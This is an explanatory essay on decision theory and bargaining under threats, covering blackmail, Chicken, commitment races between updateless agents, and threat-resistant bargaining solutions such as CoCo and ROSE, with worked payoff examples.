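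Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT victim does not have this problem, because her blackmailer does not run the program if she predicts that the victim will refuse to pay. If the blackmailer ran the program regardless of her prediction, the victim's policy would not affect whether she received the letter, and an FDT victim would pay the $1,000, as a CDT victim does. A blackmailer who knows this has a reason to ignore her own predictions.

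Arbital suggests that player 2 should refuse, or at least refuse often enough that player 1 gains nothing by threatening her. The aim is a no-blackmail equilibrium, in which agents make deals that benefit both sides and ignore threats of mutual destruction. Arbital lists the general derivation of such an equilibrium as an open problem.

Adding a rule against giving in to threats would not solve the problem. The rule would need a definition of a threat, and player 1 could adopt a matching rule against backing down, because the two players are in largely symmetrical positions.

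*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which threats work, suggests a possible argument against making threats. The argument concerns an updateless agent that reasons from a point before it knew whether it would be the threatener or the victim. If the two roles were equally likely, the money that threats transfer cancels out on average, and the damage from threats that are carried out is a pure loss. The agent should therefore not threaten anyone, even if it later turns out to be the stronger party. But the argument requires the agent's decision to be strongly linked to the decisions of others who might threaten it, and it doesn't apply to an agent that always expected to be the stronger party.

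### Giving in with a limited probability

In 2024, Mikhail Samin proposed using the probabilistic acceptance rule to decide how often to give in to a threat.

His main example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or stand firm:

- If both swerve, each gets 0.
- If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5.
- If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −100.

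The drivers could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2. Samin treats this as the fair value. If one driver commits to standing firm and the other swerves with probability p, the committed driver expects

5p − 100(1 − p)

This is less than 2 if p is below 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. At 97 per cent, he expects 1.85, so he would have done slightly better to accept the coin toss.

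If he commits anyway, the driver who follows the rule has an expected payoff of −3.97, compared with −1 if she always swerved and −100 if she never did. The rule therefore leaves her about 3 worse off than always swerving, with a 3 per cent chance of a crash.

A worse crash hardly changes her expected loss, because the more the committed driver has to lose, the less often she needs to refuse to swerve. If each driver lost 10,000 in a crash, she could swerve up to 99.97 per cent of the time, and her expected loss from crashes would still be about 3. But when the threatener has much less to lose than the target, following the rule gives the target a large expected loss.

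*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a case in which Alice can press a button that destroys all $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000 not to press it. To keep Alice from profiting on average, Bob must pay no more than a third of the time. In a second version, Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost Alice $2,500, so Bob can pay more often without her profiting.

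The general limit on p is (F + C)/(G + C), where F is what the threatener gets without making the threat, G is what he gets if the target gives in, and C is what he loses if she refuses. The table gives this limit for the blackmail case and both versions of the button, and shows what the target loses if he makes the threat anyway.

| Threat | Highest probability of paying | Target's expected loss at this probability | Loss if the target always pays |
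|---|---|---|---|
| The blackmailer's program | 99.9% | $1,998 | $1,000 |
| Alice's button | 33.3% | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| Alice's button, if Bob retaliates | 71.4% | $3,857 | $1,000 |

Refusing the blackmailer one time in a thousand is enough to deter her, because a refusal would lose her $1,000,000 too. Schwarz's objection is less damaging when such rare refusals are enough. If the demand is $1 and ruin would cost each side $1,000,000, the victim needs to refuse only about once in a million times, so receiving the demand costs the victim about $2 on average instead of $1. A causal decision theorist would still object to refusing on that one occasion. The rule also works only if the blackmailer knows the victim's probability of paying and cares about her own average gain.

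The target needs to know what the threatener stands to lose. If a crash would cost the other driver only 10, the target should swerve no more than 80 per cent of the time. If she wrongly believes it would cost him 100 and swerves 97 per cent of the time, he expects 4.55 from committing, more than twice the fair value. Threateners therefore have a reason to exaggerate their own losses. Samin advises refusing outright when the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs.

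The proposal describes a policy that would discourage threats but doesn't derive it from a general decision rule, as a solution to Arbital's problem would. When a commenter asked for a formal derivation, another commenter recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem about a year earlier. Like the original acceptance rule, Samin's version takes the fair value as given.

### Boulders, rent and the choice of baseline

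A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her should swerve every time. Nobody sent it, so her policy doesn't affect how many boulders roll down the hill. If she applied the 97 per cent rule to boulders, she would crash 3 per cent of the time without deterring any of them.

But suppose an agent makes itself as unresponsive as a boulder because it expects drivers to swerve. Samin thinks an LDT driver should treat this as a threat, since the agent did it to influence drivers like her. The same applies to someone who sends a representative with no authority to negotiate, since the sender chose him because he would be unresponsive.

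This gives agents a reason to imitate natural boulders. Suppose a driver can't tell imitators from natural boulders, and her rule would persuade every imitator to accept the coin toss instead. Compared with always swerving, the rule lowers her payoff by about 3 for each natural boulder she meets and raises it by 3, from −1 to 2, for each imitator it deters. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if, without it, she would meet at least about as many imitators as natural boulders.

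Eviction is a more ordinary case. A landlord who has another tenant waiting would evict a tenant who stops paying even if her decision influenced nobody, because she wants the new tenant's rent. An LDT tenant therefore pays, just as he would swerve to avoid a boulder. If nobody else wants the flat, eviction leaves the landlord with legal costs and an empty flat. Her only reason to evict is then to make tenants pay, so by the same test the eviction is a threat.

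Many people would say that the landlord is entitled to her flat in either case. They are measuring harm against a different situation, or baseline. *Factors of extortion scenarios* defines extortion relative to a default option and suggests that the default might be what each party would do if it simply maximised its own utility. Another possible baseline is what would have happened if the parties had never met. The table applies both baselines.

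| Action | Default is what the party would do out of self-interest alone | Default is that the parties never met |
|---|---|---|
| A blackmailer publishes a secret at a cost to herself | Threat | Threat |
| A landlord evicts a tenant and has another waiting | Not a threat | Not a threat |
| A landlord evicts a tenant and has nobody waiting | Threat | Not a threat |
| A Responder refuses $1 out of $10 | Threat | Not a threat |
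| A state fines people who fail to help in an emergency | Threat | Threat |

Whether the Responder's refusal counts as a threat depends on the choice of baseline. A Responder who cares only about money would accept $1 if refusing had no influence on the Proposer. On the self-interest baseline, refusing is therefore a threat, and a Proposer who ignores all threats would offer her $1. On the other baseline, she is only declining a trade, which leaves the Proposer no worse off than if they had never met. The LDT case for refusing both low offers and blackmail therefore needs something like that baseline.

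The second baseline doesn't always match people's judgements either. Fining people who fail to help in an emergency makes them worse off than if the state had left them alone, yet most people benefit from living under such a law. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people may consider a practice legitimate if it makes the average person better off. Some bargaining theorists instead use payoffs that ignore each side's power to harm the other.

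Whether the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker is making a threat also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is that he and the traveller never met, his offer of a ride for $1,000 is a trade that benefits both of them, because she would otherwise have died. But if the baseline is that people help a dying stranger for free, he is threatening to withhold help he owes her. A traveller who used the second baseline and refused every threat would turn down the ride and die in the desert.

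## Races to commit first

Refusing threats protects a target only if the threatener considers her policy before deciding whether to threaten her. If he has already bound himself to carry out the threat, her refusal cannot influence him, and both suffer the harm. So each side would like to fix its policy before learning about the other's. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019).

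### How knowing more can be a disadvantage

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents who look only at the expected consequences of their options and don't care how those options came about. It has four steps:

1. Such an agent gives in to any commitment it has learned about if resisting would cost more. It also makes demands of anyone it expects to give in without retaliating.
2. Learning about another agent's commitment can therefore leave it worse off. If it had fixed its own policy first, the other agent would have had to adapt.
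3. Each agent gains by committing early. It would choose a better commitment if it thought for longer, but it might then discover something that makes it give in.
4. Agents who commit in ignorance of each other may choose incompatible policies.

They would all benefit if everyone waited, but each has a reason to go a little earlier than the rest.

Agents may even make these commitments to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two agents who each resolve to punish bullies heavily but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other objects to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which sets the players' gains in proportion to the most each could get.

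These solutions differ in the earlier example where the Responder can receive no more than $6 of the $10. The Nash solution gives each player $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, like Gauthier's rule, gives the Proposer $6.25 and the Responder $3.75. A Proposer who asks for $6.25 may think he is being fair, but a Responder committed to the Nash solution will punish him for asking too much.

Kokotajlo is mainly worried about AI systems that can rewrite their own code, since this could make drastic commitments easy to adopt and easy to prove. Most people can't bind themselves like this. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks the reader to imagine that she could have made the threat credible.

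One commenter objected that a commitment is useless if the other side doesn't see it. In Chicken, a driver could put on a blindfold, and the other driver would then gain nothing by throwing away his steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is much like a commitment, because the blindfolded driver has to act on what she already believes. If she believes the other driver will swerve, she drives straight.

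### Two confident drivers

With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, the fair coin toss is worth 2 to each driver. A driver prefers standing firm if she thinks the probability that the other will yield is above about 0.971. At 0.98, she expects 2.9 from standing firm. If he has the same belief about her, both stand firm and each gets −100.

Both drivers calculated correctly, and their belief might be accurate for the population as a whole. If 2 per cent of drivers stand firm and the rest yield to them, a driver who stands firm gets 2.9 on average, because she crashes only when she meets another of the 2 per cent.

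Committing benefits a driver only while few others do it. Suppose uncommitted drivers swerve for anyone who has committed and toss a coin to decide who swerves when they meet each other. A driver then does better by committing only if fewer than about 2.9 per cent of drivers have committed. If a crash gave each driver a payoff of only −10, the limit would rise to 25 per cent, so drivers have a reason to race to commit in many more cases when crashes are less harmful.

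In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), the philosopher Allan Gibbard considers a player who rates each strategy by how well it would do if her opponent foresaw it and made his best reply. Standing firm scores 5, because the opponent's best reply is to swerve, while swerving scores −1. Two drivers who follow this rule both stand firm and crash, because each reasons as if she moved first, although neither does.

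Gibbard traces the mistake to two meanings of "if I stand firm, he will have expected it". He imagines that he has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a test. He is good at sums, so he can be confident that if he is going to mark $130, the total is $130. But this gives him no reason to mark $130, because the total is $125 whatever he marks, and if he marked $130 he would get nothing.

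If the other driver simulates her, an LDT driver would accept the inference that Gibbard rejects, because the other driver's expectation then depends on what her procedure outputs. She would be wrong to accept it merely because the other driver is rational and well informed. The two drivers can't each take the other's policy as given.

This limit holds even when agents can read each other's code. Gibbard imagines two robots playing ampeh, a game from Ghana in which two players jump and land on one foot at the same moment. One wins if their feet match, and the other wins if they differ. If neither robot could randomise and each could predict the other in time, one would always get a match and the other would always avoid one, which is impossible. So at least one robot must fail to predict the other in time, even if it can read the other's entire program.

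### An order of thoughts

Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, because the agent uses its beliefs at that moment to settle how it will respond to every offer and threat it could receive.

An agent with unlimited reasoning power could work out all the consequences of its beliefs before committing to anything. A real agent has to decide how long to think about game theory, and about what other agents' programs would do, before it commits. But thinking about another agent roughly simulates it, so the agent can discover the other's commitment without receiving any message.

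Suppose Ann and Bob play Chicken by pressing buttons in separate rooms at the same moment. Before settling her own policy, Ann works out that Bob will stand firm, so she swerves. Bob had guessed that she would reason this way and settled on standing firm without thinking further about her. Bob committed first, regardless of who started thinking earlier, because Ann's choice depends on his policy and his policy doesn't depend on her final choice.

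Yudkowsky denies that this gives an updateless agent reason to fear learning things. On his account, the agent responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant.

He was replying to a 2024 critique by Martín Soto, who agreed that the agent can learn whatever it likes but argued that it still has to decide which facts its actions should depend on. A driver who lets her choice depend on the other driver's avoids crashes but lets him dictate what she does, while ignoring his choice preserves her bargaining power but risks a crash. She can't wait to decide between these until she knows what he will do, because her decision would then depend on the information she was deciding whether to use.

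### The same reasoning for threatener and target

The argument for refusing threats depends on the assumption that the threatener adapts to the target's policy. But the threatener can likewise assume that the target adapts to his. If he is certain to threaten her whatever her policy is, and she adapts to that, she gives in.

The table shows this with the amounts from the earlier blackmail case, where the demand is $1,000 and carrying out the threat costs each side $1,000,000. The threatener's payoff comes first.

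| | She refuses whatever he does | She pays only if he would threaten regardless |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens only if he expects her to pay | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| He threatens whatever she does | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 | $1,000, −$1,000 |

Against any fixed policy of his, refusing unconditionally never earns her more than adapting, so she gains from it only if it changes his policy. Similarly, he gains from threatening unconditionally only if she adapts. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, one where she refuses unconditionally and he adapts, and one where he threatens unconditionally and she adapts. If both choose their unconditional policies, they get the worst outcome in the table.

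A common answer to commitment races is to commit to a fair demand and to refuse unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy or if the other side makes its best reply. A player who commits this way has declined to make her own policy a best reply to the other player's, because she doesn't want him to exploit her. She can't be very confident that he hasn't reasoned the same way.

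Some differences between threateners and targets may favour targets. Someone who commits to threatening everybody in the blackmail case loses money if more than about one target in a thousand refuses, so a fairly small group of targets who reason alike could protect all the others. But if a threat costs only $500 to carry out and brings in $1,000 when it works, the threatener loses money only if more than two thirds of targets refuse. A critic of Samin's rule for giving in to threats acknowledged that cooperation among targets might make a world without threats more likely, but thought other asymmetries could make it less likely.

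Potential targets can also cooperate by more ordinary means. In a later discussion, Kokotajlo observed that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it.

### Updateless agents with different priors

The quality of an updateless agent's policy depends on the agent's prior beliefs. Soto argued that no rule independent of those beliefs can determine when an agent should let its actions depend on what others do. Two agents may each choose the policy they judge best and still end up in a conflict that both wanted to avoid.

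DiGiovanni makes the same point about Chicken. If two updateless drivers both refuse to let their choices depend on each other's, they are again playing the ordinary simultaneous game. Each has a reason to drive straight to the extent that she thinks, on her prior, that the other is likely to swerve.

The two drivers who each had a credence of 0.98 could have avoided the crash if they had known they reasoned alike. Each would then have known that if she stood firm, the other would too, and an LDT driver would have preferred the coin toss to that. So the crash depends on each driver thinking the other's decision is largely independent of her own.

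Sharing a decision theory isn't enough to link two agents' decisions. DiGiovanni points out that agents can aim to follow the same theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other or use different shortcuts. Experience won't necessarily make them bargain alike either, because the way of bargaining that works best depends on which opponents an agent has met, and that varies between agents.

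Soto doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily, but not copies of itself. Similarly, more capable bargainers get better at coordinating, but also at taking a slightly larger share. He thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent agents would converge on one degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of opponents accept fair demands than unfair ones. But he thinks the usual arguments for this conclusion are too confident, because nobody knows what priors such agents would have, and the likelihood of conflict depends heavily on those priors.

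### Refusing to reward the first mover

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only among agents who respond foolishly to a committed opponent. Against an opponent who uses his acceptance rule, a player who demands $6 of the $10 gets slightly less than the fair $5 on average, however early the player commits. Yudkowsky is especially suspicious of the idea that an agent could win $9 by thinking less than its opponent.

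Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well. His argument concerned agents who look only at consequences, and he wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would be any wiser. Refusing to reward an opponent also doesn't prevent him from doing harm. Someone who committed to demanding $6 because he expected everyone to agree has made a bad bet, but the player who refuses him still loses her share.

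Soto raised a harder case, in which the opponent tries to change the rule itself. Suppose he considers $7 his fair share and punishes other players according to how far their idea of fairness is from his. A player who adapted to this would accept his idea of a fair split. Yudkowsky answered that a sensible player gives no advantage to an opponent for reasoning at a higher level, so nothing the opponent could do would change her policy. Soto replied that this refusal is itself an idea of fairness, about how to reason rather than how to divide the money, and that other agents might not share it.

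DiGiovanni has a separate objection to Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal that players work down lists of deals that get gradually worse for both. An agent who expects its opponent to back down may not want to take part, because joining makes disagreement less harmful and could encourage the opponent to demand more. The opponent could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the agent had stayed out.

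Another proposal treats the choice of a decision procedure as a move in the game. One of Soto's commenters suggested a program that first looks for a joint policy that is good for both players. If that fails, it holds the other player's expected payoff slightly below what that policy would have given them and, within that limit, maximizes its own. Anyone choosing a program to play against it therefore does best to choose one that visibly cooperates. This extends the probabilistic acceptance rule to other games. It has the same limitation, because the first step works only if the two programs use compatible criteria for a good joint policy.

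A more modest suggestion is that an agent be updateless about observations but update on the results of its own calculations. Such an agent has no reason to stop thinking early. It would pay Parfit's driver, and it would accept some losses when someone exploits what it has worked out. Soto doubted that all agents would refrain from exploiting others in this way, and noted that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp.

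### Open-minded updatelessness

Agents make some bad commitments because they never considered certain possibilities. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes that an agent should revise its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best under the revised prior, as far as its past actions allow.

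This differs from ordinary updating. A driver who learns that some opponents are reckless adds reckless opponents to her prior, but she doesn't then adjust their probability based on what her current opponent has done.

In their example, Alice plays Chicken against an opponent who moves first. He predicts her policy perfectly and stands firm only if he expects her to swerve in response. She gets 0 if he swerves and she stands firm, −1 if she swerves after he stands firm, and −10 if they crash. If she knows of no other kind of opponent, her best policy is to stand firm whatever he does, because he will predict this and swerve.

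Now suppose that some opponents stand firm whatever they predict, and that Alice thinks of this only when she sees her opponent stand firm. Let c be the probability she should have given to such an opponent from the start. If she always stands firm, she loses 10c on average. If she swerves whenever he stands firm, she loses 1, because both kinds of opponent will then stand firm. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if c is above one in ten.

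A calculating opponent who foresees that Alice will think of reckless opponents and swerve can exploit her by standing firm. She could prevent this by keeping her original policy whenever changing it would make her exploitable, but she would then crash into every opponent who really is reckless. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can guarantee both protection from this kind of exploitation and the best policy under the corrected prior. They prefer the best policy and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

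Demski argues for open-mindedness on other grounds in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024). An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, but such a prior includes strange possibilities that can distort an updateless agent's behaviour forever. He imagines a prior that gives a 50 per cent chance to a world run by lizards, who richly reward agents for not being updateless. An updateless agent with this prior might behave as the lizards would like even after it finds itself on Earth, because it chose its policy to do well in both worlds.

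Demski concludes that agents should be updateless relative to the right prior while continuing to learn which prior is right. He does not have a complete rule for distinguishing this learning from the updating that agents should avoid.

Open-mindedness can let an agent revise a commitment to one standard of fairness that it made because it had never heard of another. But it doesn't end the race to commit first. DiGiovanni points out that even when two open-minded agents know every relevant possibility, each may still prefer to make demands that don't depend on the other's.

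### The missing general theory

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has thought about this problem on and off since 2009. He said he did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for the Ultimatum Game into a general decision theory, even an informal one, and that others who had tried seemed to be stuck at roughly the same point. He thought it plausible that no such theory exists, and that capable agents would try to win the races as cleverly as they could, perhaps with some trading.

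Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he could not resolve. He had described properties that he thought a solution must have, and these were enough to rule out some proposals but not to derive the right one.

Kokotajlo suggested looking beyond simple decision rules. An agent could put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it had worked out good principles for bargaining, and it could draw on the norms that human societies have developed for getting along. This might work if most agents are equally cautious, but the original argument gives each of them a reason to be less cautious.

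Later posts have linked to Kokotajlo's. One, from April 2025, is titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Another, from April 2026, sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are meant to make failed bargains less harmful without first settling who should yield.

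## Bargaining solutions meant to ignore threats

The probabilistic acceptance rule requires a fair point, and economists have several formulas that select a division from a description of the game. The best-known formulas give more to a player who can make disagreement worse for the other side, so an agent that used them to set its fair point would give in to threats before bargaining began. In 2022, a pseudonymous forum writer called Diffractor proposed the ROSE value to avoid this.

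### The Nash, Shapley and CoCo solutions

John Nash's bargaining solution (1950) selects the outcome, or lottery over outcomes, with the largest product of the players' gains over a fixed disagreement point:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs. If they are dividing $10 and get nothing without a deal, each gets $5. Suppose the Proposer could take $4 from the Responder if they failed to agree. The Responder's disagreement payoff would fall to −$4, and the solution would give the Proposer $7 and the Responder $3. When the players divide a fixed sum, a player gains 50 cents for every dollar by which he can lower the other's disagreement payoff.

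The Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, divides what a group can earn together. To calculate it, add the players to the group in a random order, pay each the amount by which she raises the group's earnings, and average over all the orders. With two players, player 1 gets

½ v(1) + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

where v is the amount that a player, or both together, can guarantee whatever anyone else does. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, apply it to this game, in which player 1 chooses the row:

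| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without an agreement, the players choose Up and Left. Player 1 is then much like a Responder who has been offered $1 out of $6, and choosing Down is like refusing the offer. She can guarantee herself 1, player 2 can guarantee only 0, and together they can get a total of 6. The Shapley value is therefore 3.5 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2.

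Kohlberg and Neyman then make the refusal worse for player 1, who now gets −1 from Down and Left. The Shapley value stays the same, even though carrying out the threat now hurts her more. Shapley himself noted this difficulty. His method treats a threat that harms only its target the same as one that harms both players.

The CoCo value (short for cooperative-competitive) does take the cost of a threat into account. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, assume that the players can make binding agreements, pay each other, and value every dollar equally. They split a game with payoffs A and B into two parts. One is a team game in which each player gets (A + B)/2. The other is a zero-sum game in which player 1 gets (A − B)/2 and player 2 loses the same amount. Player 1's CoCo value is

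½ max(A + B) + ½ val(A − B)

where val(A − B) is the largest lead over player 2 that she can guarantee. Player 2 gets the rest of the maximum total. In Kohlberg and Neyman's first game, player 1 can guarantee a lead of zero by playing Down, so each gets 3. When Down costs her more, the best lead she can guarantee is −1, and she gets 2.5 to player 2's 3.5.

In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1.

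| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns $300 and vendor 2 earns $100. Together they earn the most, $680, if she has the beach to herself and he goes to the airport. She can guarantee earning $200 more than he does, so her CoCo value is $440 and his is $240. To reach these amounts, she pays him $160. If they couldn't pay each other, the Nash solution would have them toss a coin for the beach, which would give her $420 and him $140 on average.

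In the Ultimatum Game, CoCo gives each player $5, as the other two solutions do.

### Why more damaging options pay

Suppose a player acquires an option that she doesn't want to use but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. Diffractor (2022) points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the CoCo value then entitles her to another $500. She never has to use the option, because it affects only the zero-sum part of the calculation. If everyone bargained this way, everyone would have a reason to invent worse ways of hurting others.

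One commenter doubted that this counts against the solution, arguing that people already live under agreements not to harm each other and that thinking about threats feels like cancelling those agreements. That may explain why people dislike the result, but the incentive remains for anyone who hasn't yet reached such an agreement.

In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies certain axioms. For games without private information, there are five:

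- The players get the largest possible total.
- Adding a fixed sum to all of a player's payoffs adds the same sum to her value.
- A player whose payoff is always higher than the other's gets at least as much.
- Adding a strategy that duplicates a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
- An additional strategy never lowers a player's value.

A solution that doesn't reward threats has to violate at least one of these axioms, and Diffractor rejects the last. The proof shows that a player who can use only her best strategy in the zero-sum game must get at least her CoCo value. By the last axiom, she must still get at least that much when she can also use all her other strategies.

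Diffractor thinks this step is the mistake. It may make sense to pay a lot to someone who, through bad luck, can only do harm, but that is no reason to pay someone who could do something else. Similarly, in Chicken, a driver whose car came without a steering wheel will get her way, but if she had one, the other driver could reasonably ask her to swerve some of the time.

Another commenter replied that an updateless or functional decision theorist can choose any policy, including driving straight if bargaining fails. On that view, the threats behind the CoCo value are policies such an agent might really adopt.

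Diffractor first proposed using a correlated equilibrium as the fallback instead. This is like a Nash equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for herself given what the other does, except that the players may coordinate using a shared random signal. The players then evenly split any gain over the fallback. But many games have several correlated equilibria, and the proposal doesn't determine which one to use.

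### ROSE when one player can only pay

Diffractor's later solution is easiest to see when Bob chooses between several options and Alice can do nothing but pay him. Their ROSE values are:

- Bob: max U(Bob)
- Alice: max [U(Alice) + U(Bob)] − max U(Bob)

In other words, Bob gets his own best payoff, and Alice gets the largest joint payoff minus that amount. Suppose he has two options:

| Option | Alice | Bob | Total |
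|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 10 | 3 | 13 |

Left to himself, Bob would choose X. Under both ROSE and CoCo he chooses Y, but Alice pays him different amounts. Under ROSE, she pays him $1, just enough to make up for what he loses by not choosing X. (Diffractor adds a cent so that he strictly prefers the deal.) Under CoCo, she pays him $5.50, because he could end up $4 ahead of her by choosing X.

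Now give Bob a button that destroys $20 of Alice's payoff at no cost to himself.

| | CoCo: Alice, Bob | ROSE: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Without the button | 4.5, 8.5 | 9, 4 |
| With the button | −5.5, 18.5 | 9, 4 |

A simpler idea is to assume that Bob does what he likes best if bargaining fails, and then split the gain from a deal evenly. Diffractor rejects this because a tiny change in Bob's preferences could greatly change Alice's payoff. If Y paid Bob $3.99, he would prefer X, and Alice would get about $5 after the split. If Y paid him $4.01, he would choose Y even without a deal, and she would get $10. Her ROSE value would rise by only one cent between the two cases, from $9.99 to $10.

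Diffractor proves that, in games where Alice can only pay, ROSE is the only solution that satisfies five axioms:

- **Guaranteed payoffs:** each player gets at least as much as she can guarantee on her own.
- **Redundancy:** adding or removing a duplicate option changes nothing.
- **Efficiency:** the players get the largest possible total.
- **Monotonicity:** Bob never gains by losing options.
- **Threat resistance:** giving Bob costless ways to destroy payoffs changes nothing.

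The CoCo value satisfies all of these except threat resistance. Applied to the example, the proof goes as follows:

1. Start with a game in which Bob can choose Y or press a button that gives Alice 9 and himself 4. He can guarantee himself 4, and Alice gets at least 9 whatever he does. The largest total is 13, so they must get exactly 9 and 4.
2. Let Bob destroy any amount of either player's payoff. By threat resistance, their values stay the same.
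3. Add option X. Bob could already produce the same payoffs by pressing the button and destroying Alice's 9, so X is a duplicate and changes nothing.
4. Remove the button and Bob's ability to destroy payoffs. He has lost options, so he gets no more than 4. He can still guarantee 4 by choosing X, so he gets exactly 4. The largest total is still 13, so Alice gets 9.

This leaves only X and Y, the original game. The argument works for any set of options, because an option that gives Alice less than her ROSE value can't give Bob more than his best payoff, so he could always reproduce it by pressing the button and destroying something.

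### When both players can act

If Alice can act too, Bob's best payoff depends on what she does. Diffractor deals with this by imagining an initiative game, in which a coin toss decides who commits first. The player with the initiative commits to a strategy and expects the other to respond selfishly. She then pays him just enough to choose the response with the largest joint payoff instead. The most she can get this way is

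S₁ = max over her strategies of [largest joint payoff − the other's largest own payoff]

The other player can then offer her S₁ to help him reach the largest joint payoff in the whole game, M. He keeps M − S₁. Averaging over the coin toss, player 1's ROSE value is

½ (M + S₁ − S₂)

and player 2 gets the rest of M. The name stands for Random-Order Surplus Extraction.

For the hot-dog vendors, M is $680. If vendor 1 has the initiative, she commits to the beach. Vendor 2 could earn $100 at the beach or $80 at the airport, so she pays him $20 to go to the airport and gets $580. If vendor 2 has the initiative, he commits to the beach and offers her $60 to go to the airport, which would leave him with $140. She then proposes that she take the beach and he take the airport, with enough of her earnings going to him that he still gets $140. She keeps $540.

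| Solution | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | $300 | $100 |
| CoCo | $440 | $240 |
| ROSE | $560 | $120 |

If vendor 2 could destroy $200 of vendor 1's earnings at no cost, each would get $340 under CoCo, but their ROSE payoffs would not change. S₂ depends only on the difference between the joint payoff and vendor 1's best payoff, and destroying her earnings would lower both by the same amount.

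Diffractor also connects ROSE to Yudkowsky's 2013 principle for dealing with unfair offers. Suppose each vendor thinks the fair result is the one in which he or she has the initiative. Vendor 1 then thinks vendor 2 deserves $100, and vendor 2 thinks vendor 1 deserves $540. If each keeps the other from getting more than that, $40 of the $680 is left over, and splitting it evenly gives the ROSE values. Armstrong's alternative to Yudkowsky's proposal has the same steps, including the second negotiation that he thought left room for blackmail. ROSE assumes an even split in that negotiation.

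The rules of the initiative game are assumptions too. A player could answer a commitment with a policy for rewarding or punishing it, the first player could commit to a response to that policy, and so on. Diffractor stops at the first commitment because, at higher levels, the best policy seems to be to hurt the other player as much as possible unless he gives in. Stopping there keeps extortion out of the calculation, but capable agents might not stop there.

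The uniqueness proof above doesn't cover this version. Diffractor later found a similar proof for two players who can both act, but wasn't satisfied with the axioms it needed.

### More than two players

Economists often extend two-player solutions to more players by treating each coalition and everyone outside it as two large players, then calculating Shapley values. Using this method with ROSE can give a player less than it could guarantee alone. Diffractor's example is a group house with a bomb that counts as a player and gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. The housemates would much rather pay the bomb a dollar than have it explode.

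The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, but its calculated share is close to −1 in a large house, and −0.9 with nineteen housemates. Any coalition the bomb joins has to pay it, so its contribution seems negative. The housemates therefore pay it too little, and it explodes.

Diffractor instead ranks all the players in a random order. Each player can extract surplus from those ranked below her, and her ROSE value is her average payoff over all the orders. Diffractor proves that this version has several desirable properties:

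- It maximises the total payoff and gives every player at least what she can guarantee.
- It gives interchangeable players the same amount.
- A small change in payoffs has only a small effect.
- Costless ways to destroy a fixed amount of anyone's payoff have no effect.

Nobody has shown that it is the only solution with these properties. In *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions* (2024), ProgramCrafter sketches variants in which some sequences of moves count more than others, or payments lose value in transit.

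### Several answers without side payments

When players can't pay each other, the slope of the Pareto frontier still gives a local exchange rate between their payoffs. One can use this rate to define an imaginary currency, calculate the ROSE or CoCo value in it, and look for a point where nobody has to pay anyone. With CoCo, this method gives the Nash solution in ordinary bargaining problems. John Harsanyi found an equivalent general solution in 1963.

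Let w₁ and w₂ convert the players' payoffs into the imaginary currency, and let m₁ and m₂ be the most each could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. The conditions are:

- Nash: w₁(u₁ − d₁) = w₂(u₂ − d₂)
- ROSE: w₁(m₁ − u₁) = w₂(m₂ − u₂)

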